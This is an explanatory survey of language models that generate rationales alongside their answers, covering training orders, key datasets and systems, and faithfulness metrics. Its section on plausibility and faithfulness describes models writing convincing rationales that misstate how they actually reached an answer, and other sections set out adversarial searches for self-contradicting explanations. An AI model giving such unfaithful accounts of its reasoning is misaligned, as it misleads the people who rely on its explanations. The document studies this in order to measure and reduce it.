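# Self-rationalization in language models: generating explanations with answers, and training small models on a teacher's explanations

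## What a self-rationalizing model is

A self-rationalizing model is a language model that generates both an answer and a short text giving reasons for it. Researchers in natural language processing call this text a rationale or a natural language explanation. Much of their work goes back to *e-SNLI* (2018), in which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues paid crowdworkers to explain the labels of some 570,000 sentence pairs, usually in one sentence each. Researchers hope the stated reasons will help readers judge whether to rely on an answer, which they can't do from a label alone.

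The sentence pairs come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the premise "a woman in a black mesh skirt plays acoustic guitar" and the hypothesis "a woman is wearing black", the answer is entailment, and a good rationale would be "a black mesh skirt is black clothing".

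### The two orders

A self-rationalizing model assigns a probability P(o, e | x) to every combination of answer o and rationale e, given the input x. Training raises this probability for the examples in a dataset. In *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) write the objective as maximizing the product of P(o, e | x) over all training examples.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and on the tokens already generated. One of the two outputs therefore has to come first. The product rule of probability allows either:

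Answer-first order: P(o, e | x) = P(o | x) · P(e | x, o)

Rationale-first order: P(o, e | x) = P(e | x) · P(o | x, e)

Both lines are algebraically exact. A model that had learned the joint distribution perfectly would give each answer the same overall probability in either order, because summing P(e | x) · P(o | x, e) over all possible rationales gives P(o | x). But in use, a model generates only one rationale, e, and then generates the answer from P(o | x, e). If the rationale for the guitar player were "a mesh skirt need not be black", the answer "neutral" would become more likely. In the answer-first order, the same bad rationale could not affect the answer, because the model would already have generated "entailment". The answer influences the rationale instead, so a wrong answer tends to lead to a rationale that supports it.

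The order of answer and rationale only partly determines how rationales affect answers. If the answer comes first, the rationale cannot affect it at the time of use, but training on rationales can still raise or lower accuracy because it changes the same weights that produce the answers. If the rationale comes first, the answer can depend on it but doesn't have to, because the input is still available and P(o | x, e) may be nearly the same whatever e is.

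In a degenerate case, the answer and rationale are also independent given the input, so their joint probability is P(o | x) · P(e | x). The rationale can then support a different answer from the one the system gave. *Explaining Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Natural Language* (2021), a study of systems that detect faked faces in images, uses this version as a baseline.

In practice the choice of order comes down to how the training text is laid out. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, obtained the answer-first order from T5, a pretrained Google model that turns input text into output text, with no change to the architecture or the loss function. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and the word "explanation:" between the label and the rationale. In that style, the example gives these training strings, where [premise] and [hypothesis] stand for its two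 sentences:

| Order | Text the model reads | Text it learns to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | explain nli premise: [premise] hypothesis: [hypothesis] | entailment explanation: a black mesh skirt is black clothing |
| Rationale-first | explain nli premise: [premise] hypothesis: [hypothesis] | explanation: a black mesh skirt is black clothing answer: entailment |

*Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) describes two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, whose training strings differ only in whether the label or the explanation comes first.

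The rationale-first order has the same form as chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the same equations for both, with one model generating the rationale and the answer. The two differ in their history. Researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to get better answers and at first elicited it through prompts, whereas they wanted rationales as justifications and trained models to produce them.

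### Free text and highlights

A rationale here is free text and may contain any words. An older kind of explanation, the highlight, marks words of the input as the reason for the answer. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) calls free-text rationales abstractive and highlights extractive. Sun defines the most common form of highlight as a list of numbers, one per input token, each estimating how much that token mattered to the prediction.

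In the guitar player example, a highlight might mark "black mesh skirt" in the premise and "wearing black" in the hypothesis. The reader has to infer that a woman in a skirt is wearing it, which is easy. In other cases, the missing step is the whole explanation. Narang and colleagues give the sentence "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence" and ask who "they" are. The reason for choosing the government is a fact about governments and protesters that appears nowhere in the sentence. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, conclude that highlights necessarily fall short on tasks that require commonsense knowledge.

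Highlights have the advantage that researchers can test them directly. Deleting the highlighted words should lower the model's confidence in its answer, and keeping only those words should not change the answer. These tests are imperfect because removing words can leave ungrammatical text, such as "a woman in a plays acoustic guitar", and the model may be reacting to the bad grammar. The words of a free-text rationale are not part of the input, so tests of these rationales have had to be less direct.

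### One model or a pipeline

Besides the order of rationale and answer, designs differ in the number of models. A pipeline uses two separately trained models, an explainer that writes the rationale and a predictor that gives the answer. A self-rationalizing model does both jobs with one set of weights. The literature's names blur this distinction. Jang and Lukasiewicz, for instance, use "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain", terms that describe order, for pipelines and reserve "joint" for the single model.

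Wiegreffe and colleagues built both a pipeline and a self-rationalizing model from T5 models with 220 million parameters each. The pipeline used two of these models, for a total of 440 million parameters, and the self-rationalizing model used one. In their pipeline, the explainer reads the input and the predictor reads only the rationale (plus the answer choices, where the task has them), so P(o | x, e) becomes P(o | e). Researchers have called such systems "faithful by construction" because the predictor must base its answer on the rationale. This guarantee covers only the predictor, however. Wiegreffe and colleagues observe that an explainer can hardly justify an answer without first implicitly choosing one, and how it does so remains obscure.

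The arrangement also needs rationales that are sufficient on their own, and many are not. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". With the premise "A woman is in the park", this correctly explains both why "A person is in the park" follows and why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction, so a predictor given only the explanation cannot determine the right label. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much performance drops when the predictor has only the rationale. They used human-written rationales, so poor generation could not be the cause. On one version of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human explanations, a predictor scored 68.6% from the rationale alone and 80.8% when also given the question. On e-SNLI the gap was only about one point, probably because its instructions asked annotators for self-contained explanations.

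A pipeline can use partly annotated data more easily than a single model can. If the predictor comes first and takes no rationale as input, it can train on examples that have only labels, which are far cheaper to collect than explanations. A single model can also learn from partly annotated data. Narang and colleagues trained one on a mixture, leaving out the word "explain" wherever an example had no explanation. Jang and Lukasiewicz therefore overstate the pipeline's advantage when they later say that a single model can learn only from fully explained examples.

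### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose a model has learned to answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences share a conspicuous word. In the guitar example, "black" occurs in both sentences, so the model answers "entailment", which is correct. It then generates the rationale "a black mesh skirt is black clothing". This is true and supports the answer, and any annotator would approve it, but the skirt had nothing to do with the model's choice. If the premise were changed to "a woman in a red skirt plays a black guitar", the model would still answer "entailment", although the right answer would now be neutral. A reader could not have foreseen this error from the original rationale.

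Similar shortcuts are common in the data. Camburu and colleagues cite a model that was given only the hypothesis, without the premise, and still got 67% of the labels right, compared with about a third for guessing among the three labels. Certain words help predict the label. For example, "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the terms most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's prediction. The skirt rationale is plausible but unfaithful, whereas "Both sentences contain the word black" would have been faithful but unconvincing. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant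 will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the system's actual reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from these definitions that human ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, a rule much research had ignored. People who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make good decisions because the right answers would come with sensible-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing about how the system works.

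The problem is acute for self-rationalizing models because their training objective rewards a rationale for resembling what a person wrote, and that person was justifying the correct label without having seen the model. The objective contains no term for the model's own computation, so it rewards only plausibility. Narang and colleagues conceded that their own system might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Wiegreffe and colleagues add that a large enough network could learn to label and to imitate human rationales as separate skills that share little. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find the same mistake in how readers interpret a newer technique for putting a network's internal states into words. Readers take the text as a report on a process when training has only paired it with that process.

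The order of the rationale and the answer limits which can influence the other, but it doesn't determine whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A model that writes its rationale first may already be likely to answer "entailment" because of the repeated word, and may then generate a rationale to match and give that answer. A rationale written after the answer could in principle still be faithful.

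Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any readable explanation simplifies the process behind a prediction, so it will misrepresent that process for some inputs, and a critic who looks hard enough will always find one. Calling every method unfaithful doesn't help anyone choose between them. They propose asking how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, a model might handle most sentences about clothing by their meaning but rely on shared words when the sentences are long. Its rationales would then deserve trust only for the shorter sentences. This proposal seems right, but it requires a scale for measuring faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg left to the field to develop. Six years later, Sun reports that the scale is still missing because, without an observable ground truth for a model's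 reasoning, it is unclear whether current measures capture faithfulness, mere consistency between outputs, or something narrower.

Simulatability is one stand-in researchers have used. It is the accuracy with which an observer (a person or another model) predicts the model's answer from the input and the rationale, minus the accuracy from the input alone. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) shows that, by construction, a rationale that merely repeats the model's answer gets the best possible score. For example, "The answer is entailment" helps any observer predict the answer but doesn't explain it.

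### Training terms and recurring tasks

Human explanations are expensive, so researchers have increasingly replaced them with generated ones. A teacher is a model whose outputs serve as training data, and a student is the model that learns from them. For the guitar example, a teacher could generate an answer and a rationale, and the student could train on them as though an annotator had written them. Answers and rationales used this way are called pseudo-labels, and either or both can be wrong.

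In self-training, the pseudo-labels come from an earlier version of the same model or from a teacher of the same size. In rationale distillation, they come from a larger teacher, and a smaller student learns to generate the teacher's rationales. Sometimes the teacher's prompt includes the correct answer and the teacher only has to justify it, producing an answer-conditioned rationale. A student's rationale is faithful if it accurately describes the student's own computation, so a rationale that accurately described how the teacher reached an answer may be unfaithful when the student repeats it.

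Few-shot learning uses only a small number of labelled examples, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, did both. They fine-tuned T5 and a question-answering variant of it on 48 examples per task, and they fitted between 28 and 45 of those examples into the prompt of OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. Their benchmark brings together four tasks, each with human-written explanations:

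- e-SNLI: decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.
- ComVE: pick the more nonsensical of two sentences.
- ECQA: choose the answer to a commonsense question from five options.
- SBIC: classify a post as offensive or not.

Marasović and colleagues assembled SBIC's rationales by rule from existing annotations, and every inoffensive post has the same one, "This post does not imply anything offensive." A model can memorize that sentence and score nearly full marks for plausibility on the inoffensive half of a balanced test set, so plausibility scores on the offensive posts are more informative.

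## Training on human-written explanations, 2018 to 2021

Gurrapu and colleagues trace the practice of training models on annotators' rationales to 2007, when Zaidan and colleagues used them to improve text classification, with explanation only a side benefit. By 2018, researchers wanted models that could explain their answers in sentences, which required far more data.

### Collecting the explanations

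e-SNLI adds explanations to SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. As *NILE* (2020) describes, the makers of SNLI gave crowdworkers an image caption as the premise and asked for one hypothesis per label. *LIREx* (2020) puts the training set at about 550,000 pairs, with about 10,000 each for validation and testing. Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for every training pair and three for every other pair, from 6,325 workers.

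The workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to it, and then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, which reminded them that the question was whether the premise supported it. For an entailment, they had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not repeat, whereas one good reason was enough for the other labels. The web form rejected explanations of fewer than three tokens, copies of either sentence, and explanations made up only of highlighted words.

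Many workers still used formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these automatically and collected replacements for them, amounting to 11% of the dataset. They then graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.6%. The rate was highest for entailments, at 19.6%, because workers often stopped after giving one reason and because many hypotheses nearly repeat part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

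Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, introduced CoS-E, a dataset of human explanations for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Version 1.0 has three options per question and 7,610 training questions, and version 1.11 has five options and 9,741 training questions. As in e-SNLI, workers highlighted words before writing their explanations, but the quality varied much more. Narang and colleagues found the explanation "health complications" given for the question "What do you fill with ink to print?", whose answer is "printer". When they asked raters whether human explanations supported the correct answers, a majority approved 78 of 100 explanations from e-SNLI but only 16 of 100 from CoS-E.

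### Explaining before or after the label

Camburu and colleagues built their models on InferSent, an existing network that reads each sentence word by word and condenses it into a vector. If u stands for the premise and v for the hypothesis, a classifier predicts the label from the combined vector

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v],

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. For the answer-first order, they added a decoder that generates an explanation from f, with the label as its first word. During training that word was the correct label, and in use it was the classifier's own prediction. The loss was a weighted sum:

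L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

The weight α was necessary because the explanation loss adds up over every word and would otherwise be much larger than the label loss. Setting α to 0.6 gave the best validation accuracy.

The rationale-first pipeline generated an explanation, and a label network then predicted the label from that explanation alone. Another version added attention, which lets the decoder use individual words of the premise and hypothesis as it generates the explanation.

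| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent without explanations | 84.0% | – |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The researchers themselves graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. For the answer-first model, they counted only the 80 pairs it labelled correctly. Explaining after the label did not reduce accuracy, but about two thirds of the explanations for these correctly labelled pairs were wrong.

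The models in the lower rows differ from the answer-first model in more than order, so order may not be why their explanations are better. Camburu and colleagues chose the answer-first model for its label accuracy, but they trained and selected the other explainers only for their explanations. Attention alone accounts for about 15 points, and they did not try it in the answer-first model.

They also trained a model on hypotheses without premises. On the first 100 test pairs, it predicted 66 labels correctly but generated only about seven correct explanations, so shortcuts that are enough to predict a label are rarely enough to explain it correctly. This is an advantage of asking for explanations, but a model that reads both the premise and the hypothesis can still use a shortcut to choose its label.

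Training on explanations also changed the sentence vectors. When Camburu and colleagues tested them on ten other language tasks, the vectors did significantly better than ordinary InferSent vectors on four and significantly worse on one. The ability to explain carried over less well. On MultiNLI, an inference dataset that covers many genres of speech and writing, only 1.9% of the pairs the model labeled correctly also had correct explanations.

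### Explanations as evidence for an answer model

Rajani and colleagues wanted explanations mainly to improve answers. Their system, CAGE, has two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, on text consisting of a question, its answer options, the words "commonsense says" and the human explanation. For a question about where a hiker put his food, with the options "recycling center", "house" and "backpack", the fine-tuned model generated "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies".

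In the second stage, they used BERT, a pretrained Google model, as a classifier to choose the answer. For each option, BERT scored a single text containing the question, the generated explanation and that option, and its answer was the option with the highest score. Because the input includes the question, BERT can choose an option without using the explanation, whereas the label network in the e-SNLI pipeline receives only the explanation.

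On version 1.0, the explanations raised validation accuracy from 63.8% for BERT alone to 72.6%. On the test set, CAGE scored 64.7%, ten points above the best earlier result. That earlier result came from a fine-tuned GPT rather than BERT, so the validation gain of about nine points is a better measure of what the explanations contributed.

The gain disappeared on the harder version, which had five options. CAGE scored 55.7% and BERT alone scored 56.7%, while BERT trained with human explanations but given none at test time scored 58.2%. Among CAGE's mistakes, Rajani and colleagues found many where the explanation contained the right answer, such as "dresser drawer" for a question about storing linens, but BERT still chose a different option.

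They also rewrote 50 explanations by hand to make them misleading, and accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%. So the answers did depend on the explanations, at least when the explanations were misleading. In an early use of simulators, people who saw only CAGE's explanations guessed its answers 42% of the time, a somewhat discouraging result.

### One loss for the answer and the rationale

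WT5, the model of Narang and colleagues, did away with the special decoders and the second stage. After an input that starts with "explain", it generates the label and the rationale as one text. If the target text consists of the tokens y₁ to y_U, the training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of a text generator:

L = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is large when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. In the guitar example, the sum runs over "entailment explanation: a black mesh skirt is black clothing". It therefore splits into a label part and a rationale part:

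L = − log P(o | x) − log P(e | x, o)

This is the negative logarithm of the answer-first factorization. It has no α, so every token counts equally, and most of the terms come from the rationale because it is longer than the label. For an example without an explanation, only the label part remains.

Narang and colleagues trained T5 models with 220 million and 11 billion parameters. The table below includes BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference explanations. Camburu and colleagues had already judged BLEU unreliable because annotators' own explanations overlap so little. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers using e-SNLI therefore compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand. Narang and colleagues had five raters judge each of 100 rationales and counted a rationale as good if a majority said it supported the model's answer.

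| | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI BLEU | e-SNLI rated good | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E BLEU | CoS-E rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 91.6% | 27.6 | – | 83.7% | – | – |
| Humans | 89.0% | 22.5 | 78% | 80.4% | 0.5 | 16% |
| WT5, 220 million | 90.9% | 32.4 | – | 59.4% | 4.6 | – |
| WT5, 11 billion | 92.3% | 33.7 | 90% | 82.7% | 5.2 | 30% |

On e-SNLI, raters preferred the large model's rationales to the annotators'. The model also outscored the annotators on BLEU, but Narang and colleagues were sensibly wary of that result, which they attributed to the model learning quirks of the dataset. The raters' preference measures only how plausible the rationales seem.

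When trained on all the e-SNLI labels but only 100 explanations, the model still got a higher BLEU score than the best earlier system. Explanations are the expensive part of such a dataset, so this result encouraged later work on learning from a handful of them.

The ability to write rationales also transferred to new data. Narang and colleagues trained the large model on e-SNLI together with MultiNLI examples that had only labels, and raters approved 82% of its rationales for MultiNLI. The 2018 model had scored 1.9%, but this comparison overstates the improvement because that model had never seen MultiNLI and its graders were stricter. Most of the improvement still probably came from pretraining, which taught T5 to write relevant English before it saw any explanations. The 2018 network had to learn that from e-SNLI as well.

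### Tying the answer to the rationale

WT5's loss does not require the rationale to draw on whatever produced the label. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) describes RExC, a 2021 system that was meant to make both depend on the same evidence. RExC first selects a highlight from the input. It passes the highlighted phrases to a separate model that generates background facts, then selects the relevant ones. It generates a rationale from these facts and the input, and a final layer then predicts the answer. In one example, the highlighted phrases are "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes", and the selected facts include "men are people" and "bicycle race requires bikes".

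Nobody labelled the right highlights or facts for training. The system learned to select them because good selections make the correct answer and the human rationale more probable. The loss for the highlight is

L₁ = − E + λ₀ Σ zᵢ + λ₁ Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁|

Here E is a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct answer and human rationale, and zᵢ ranges from 0 (word i is left out) to 1 (word i is highlighted). The λ₀ term penalizes long highlights, and the λ₁ term penalizes scattered ones by adding to the loss at every switch between selected and unselected words. A similar loss, L₂, keeps the number of facts small, and training minimizes a weighted sum of L₁ and L₂.

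RExC reached 92.9% accuracy on e-SNLI, compared with 92.1% for WT5. Among correct answers, raters scored RExC's rationales 94.9 out of 100, compared with 85.3 for WT5's and 98.1 for human ones. Without the highlight and the facts, RExC's score fell to 82.9, so most of the gain came from the background knowledge. On CoS-E, the same raters gave the human explanations 84.8, far above the 16% that Narang and colleagues reported. The two groups asked different questions and seem to have used different versions of the dataset, but a gap this wide is a good reason not to compare ratings across studies.

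The evidence that RExC's highlights mattered to its answers is fairly strong. When Majumder and colleagues deleted the highlighted words from e-SNLI and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 45 points, compared with 11 when they deleted random words. The rationales also passed two tests that Wiegreffe and colleagues had proposed, though passing them is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The model could still bypass the rationale, because its final layer also receives the input. That layer uses the generator's internal state rather than the rationale's words, and this state may contain information that readers of the rationale don't see.

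### Contradictory explanations

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for cases in which a model contradicts itself. Their target was the e-SNLI pipeline with attention, the best explainer of 2018. They kept the premise fixed and searched for a new hypothesis that would make the model explain the opposite of what it had explained before:

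1. They trained a reverse model, which takes a premise and an explanation and generates a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. They turned each of the target's explanations into contradictory statements, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into a formula typical of another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep".
3. They fed each statement, with the original premise, to the reverse model to get a new hypothesis.
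4. They ran the target on the new hypothesis and counted a contradiction if its explanation matched one of the statements word for word.

For the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the target model predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the same premise and the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

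The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations, 540 of them distinct. In a sample of 100, 82 of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic cases, or 4.5% of the number of test pairs. The true number is probably higher, because the word-for-word rule misses contradictions that are worded differently. But the researchers also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none, so an ordinary user might rarely encounter one.

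A contradiction proves that something is wrong but doesn't show what it is. Camburu and colleagues point out that a model might detect a dog in a picture when asked one question and miss it when asked another. Its explanations, "there is a dog" and "there is no dog", would both be faithful, and the error would be in its perception. In the snowboarding case, the label network received only the explanation as input, so the false statement about snowboarding led to the wrong label.

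The second step of the search also casts doubt on the best argument for the pipeline, which was the label network's score of 96.8% when it read human explanations. If annotators use "cannot" for contradictions and "implies" for entailments, a network can predict many labels from those words alone, so the score doesn't necessarily show that the network followed the explanations.

Later models had the same weakness. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster search that also adds negations and swaps in antonyms from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. On the smaller WT5, it found contradictions for 12.9% of e-SNLI test pairs in 40 minutes, while the older search took ten days to find them for 2.2%. In one example about a man on a dirt bike, WT5 labeled "A man is on a motorbike" as entailment and explained that a dirt bike is a motorbike.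 It labeled "The man is riding a motorbike" as contradiction and explained that a dirt bike is not a motorbike. WT5 gives its answer first, so the explanation cannot have caused the wrong label and may have been generated to match it.

Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations do not necessarily mean fewer contradictions. They base this on CoS-E, where raters preferred WT5's explanations to CAGE's although the search found more contradictions in WT5's. Both rates were below 1%, however. On e-SNLI, the better-rated system, NILE, had a contradiction rate of 3.1%, far lower than WT5's. Adding relevant ConceptNet facts to the input lowered the rates only to 2.4% for NILE and 11.5% for WT5.

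## First tests of whether the explanation belongs to the answer, 2020 to 2022

Up to 2020, researchers mostly judged generated rationales by how closely they resembled human ones, using BLEU or raters. Neither method tests how the model reached its answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that word overlap can favour the wrong rationale. Suppose the correct label is A and the model predicts B. The annotator's explanation argues for A, so the model gets a higher BLEU score if its rationale also argues for A, against its own prediction. In the guitar example, a model that wrongly answered "neutral" and then generated "a black mesh skirt is black clothing" would get the top score.

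### Predicting the model's answer

Simulatability compares the rationale with the model's own answer, right or wrong. The observer was originally a person, but people are slow and expensive, so researchers trained other language models, called simulators, to take their place:

1. Run the self-rationalizing model on a dataset and record its answer o and rationale e for each input x.
2. Train one simulator, S₁, to predict o from x alone.
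3. Train another, S₂, to predict o from x and e together.
4. Score each new item as 1(S₂(x, e) = o) − 1(S₁(x) = o), where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in parentheses is true and 0 if it is false.

An item scores 1 if the rationale turns a miss into a match, −1 if it turns a match into a miss, and 0 otherwise. The simulatability score is the average over all items. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula and reports much lower scores for models trained on a few hundred explained examples than for fully trained ones.

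Negative scores come from misleading explanations. For the question "When are people buying products more?", the answer was "economic boom", but a CoS-E annotator wrote only "being able to use", which repeats a different option. Hase and colleagues' simulator predicted the right option from the question alone but a wrong one when also given the explanation.

### Leakage and its correction

A rationale can also help an observer by giving the answer away. One e-SNLI premise describes a man of the cloth putting a black substance on another man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The annotator explained the label with "You can not infer they are at church." Anyone can tell from that sentence alone that the label is "neutral". Hase and colleagues call this label leakage. By their estimate, human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% of the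 time in e-SNLI. They wanted to measure what a rationale contributes beyond leakage, though they don't regard leakage as a fault, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion.

Their correction uses a third prediction, made from the rationale alone. If it matches the model's answer, the item counts as leaking. They average the item scores separately for the n₁ leaking and n₀ non-leaking items, then take the plain mean of the two averages:

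LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ over leaking items of [1(S₂(x, e) = o) − 1(S₁(x) = o)]

LAS₀ = the same average over the n₀ non-leaking items

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Here is an invented case with 100 items:

| | Items | Matches with rationale | Matches without | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 60 | 20/80 = 0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 8 | 10 | −2/20 = −0.10 |
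| All | 100 | 88 | 70 | 18/100 = 0.18 |

The raw score is 0.18, while the corrected score is ½ (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.075. The raw score doesn't show that rationales were slightly harmful when they didn't give the answer away.

The drawback of the correction is that a few items can decide the result. In the invented case, each non-leaking item counts four times as much as a leaking one. With human e-SNLI explanations, 97% of which leak, each non-leaking item would count about 32 times as much.

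Hase and colleagues used a single T5 model for all three predictions. During training they randomly removed either the input or the rationale, so that the model learned to predict without it. Without this step, the model relied too heavily on rationales and did worse on inputs alone than a model trained only on inputs. This weak baseline would have made the rationales look more useful than they were.

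### What the corrected scores showed

Hase and colleagues compared four designs, all built from T5 models with 220 million parameters. Two of them use shared weights to predict the answer and generate the rationale in separate passes. In one, the model generates the rationale from the input alone, so for a given input the rationale does not depend on the answer. In the other, the model also receives its own answer before it generates the rationale.

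The remaining two designs pass rationales to a separate answer model. One follows CAGE and generates a single rationale from the question. The other generates a rationale for every answer option, scores each option with its rationale, and presents the winning option's rationale as the explanation. The corrected scores below are in percentage points.

| Source of rationales | e-SNLI corrected score | e-SNLI BLEU | CoS-E corrected score | CoS-E BLEU |
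|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | – | 14.7 | – |
| Shared weights, from input only | −15.8 | 19.5 | −7.1 | 6.3 |
| Shared weights, from input and answer | 4.3 | 19.4 | −1.3 | 5.4 |
| Separate answer model, one rationale | 0.6 | 20.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Separate answer model, one rationale per option | 6.7 | 20.9 | 10.3 | 7.1 |

The four designs have very similar BLEU scores, but their corrected scores on e-SNLI range over more than 22 points. On both datasets, rationales generated with knowledge of the answer did better than their counterparts generated without it. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that already has an answer can argue for it, and the argument will help an observer whether or not it describes what led to the answer.

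The exact scores are also unstable. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, the per-option design scored 7.2 and 13.4 on CoS-E instead of 10.3. When they used RoBERTa, another pretrained model, as the simulator instead of T5, the score for human explanations on e-SNLI dropped from 4.3 to −1.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The explanations were the same, so the score depends on the simulator as well as the explanation.

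To check the simulator against people, three of the researchers did the same task for 600 items. Their judgments of leakage agreed fairly well with the simulator's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their item scores less well (0.29). Crowdworkers also rated the rationales on a five-point scale. Their ratings were only weakly related to the item scores, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the rationale alone. The approval that raters gave WT5 may therefore partly reflect how clearly its rationales revealed the answer.

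Hase and colleagues also trained for simulatability directly. They rewarded rationales that helped a simulator predict the model's answer from the input and rationale together, and penalized rationales that revealed the answer on their own (leakage). With the more stable of two training methods, leakage on CoS-E fell from 86% to 75% for the shared-weights model that receives its answer. But only one of four corrected scores changed significantly, and BLEU fell.

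Even a perfect simulatability score would not expose the shortcut in the guitar example, because the rationale about black clothing helps an observer predict "entailment" for the original pair. The rationale fails only when the observer must predict the answer for a changed input, such as the one with a red skirt and a black guitar. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls the first task forward simulation and the second counterfactual simulation. It uses counterfactual simulation, as does *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

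### Noise and shared words

Wiegreffe and colleagues reasoned that if the same process produces an answer and its rationale, noise should damage both at about the same point, and both should depend on the same words of the input. They tested these two conditions on their answer-first T5 models, trained on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

The noise test added random numbers to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, in steps of increasing variance. A correct answer with a garbled rationale, or the reverse, would have shown that the two were only loosely connected. One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. At variances up to 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave usable reasons, such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".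 At 25, it produced mostly punctuation.

The full results followed the same pattern. On version 1.0 of CoS-E, accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues drew similar conclusions from the other two datasets.

The test of shared words used gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change in each input token would alter an output:

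1. Rank the input tokens by their influence on the answer, and separately by their influence on the rationale.
2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens in one ranking and retrain the model on the masked text.
3. Measure the damage to the other output, and compare it with the damage from masking random tokens.

On all three datasets, masking the tokens most important to the answer damaged the rationales more than random masking did. Masking the tokens most important to the rationale lowered answer accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the tokens most important to the answer.

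Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both conditions as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and the guitar example shows why. The shortcut and the rationale about black clothing both depend on the word "black", but they use it differently, and the rationale still misstates the reason for the answer. The noise test has a similar weakness. Heavy noise corrupts the input representation that all of the model's outputs depend on, so two unrelated skills could also fail together.

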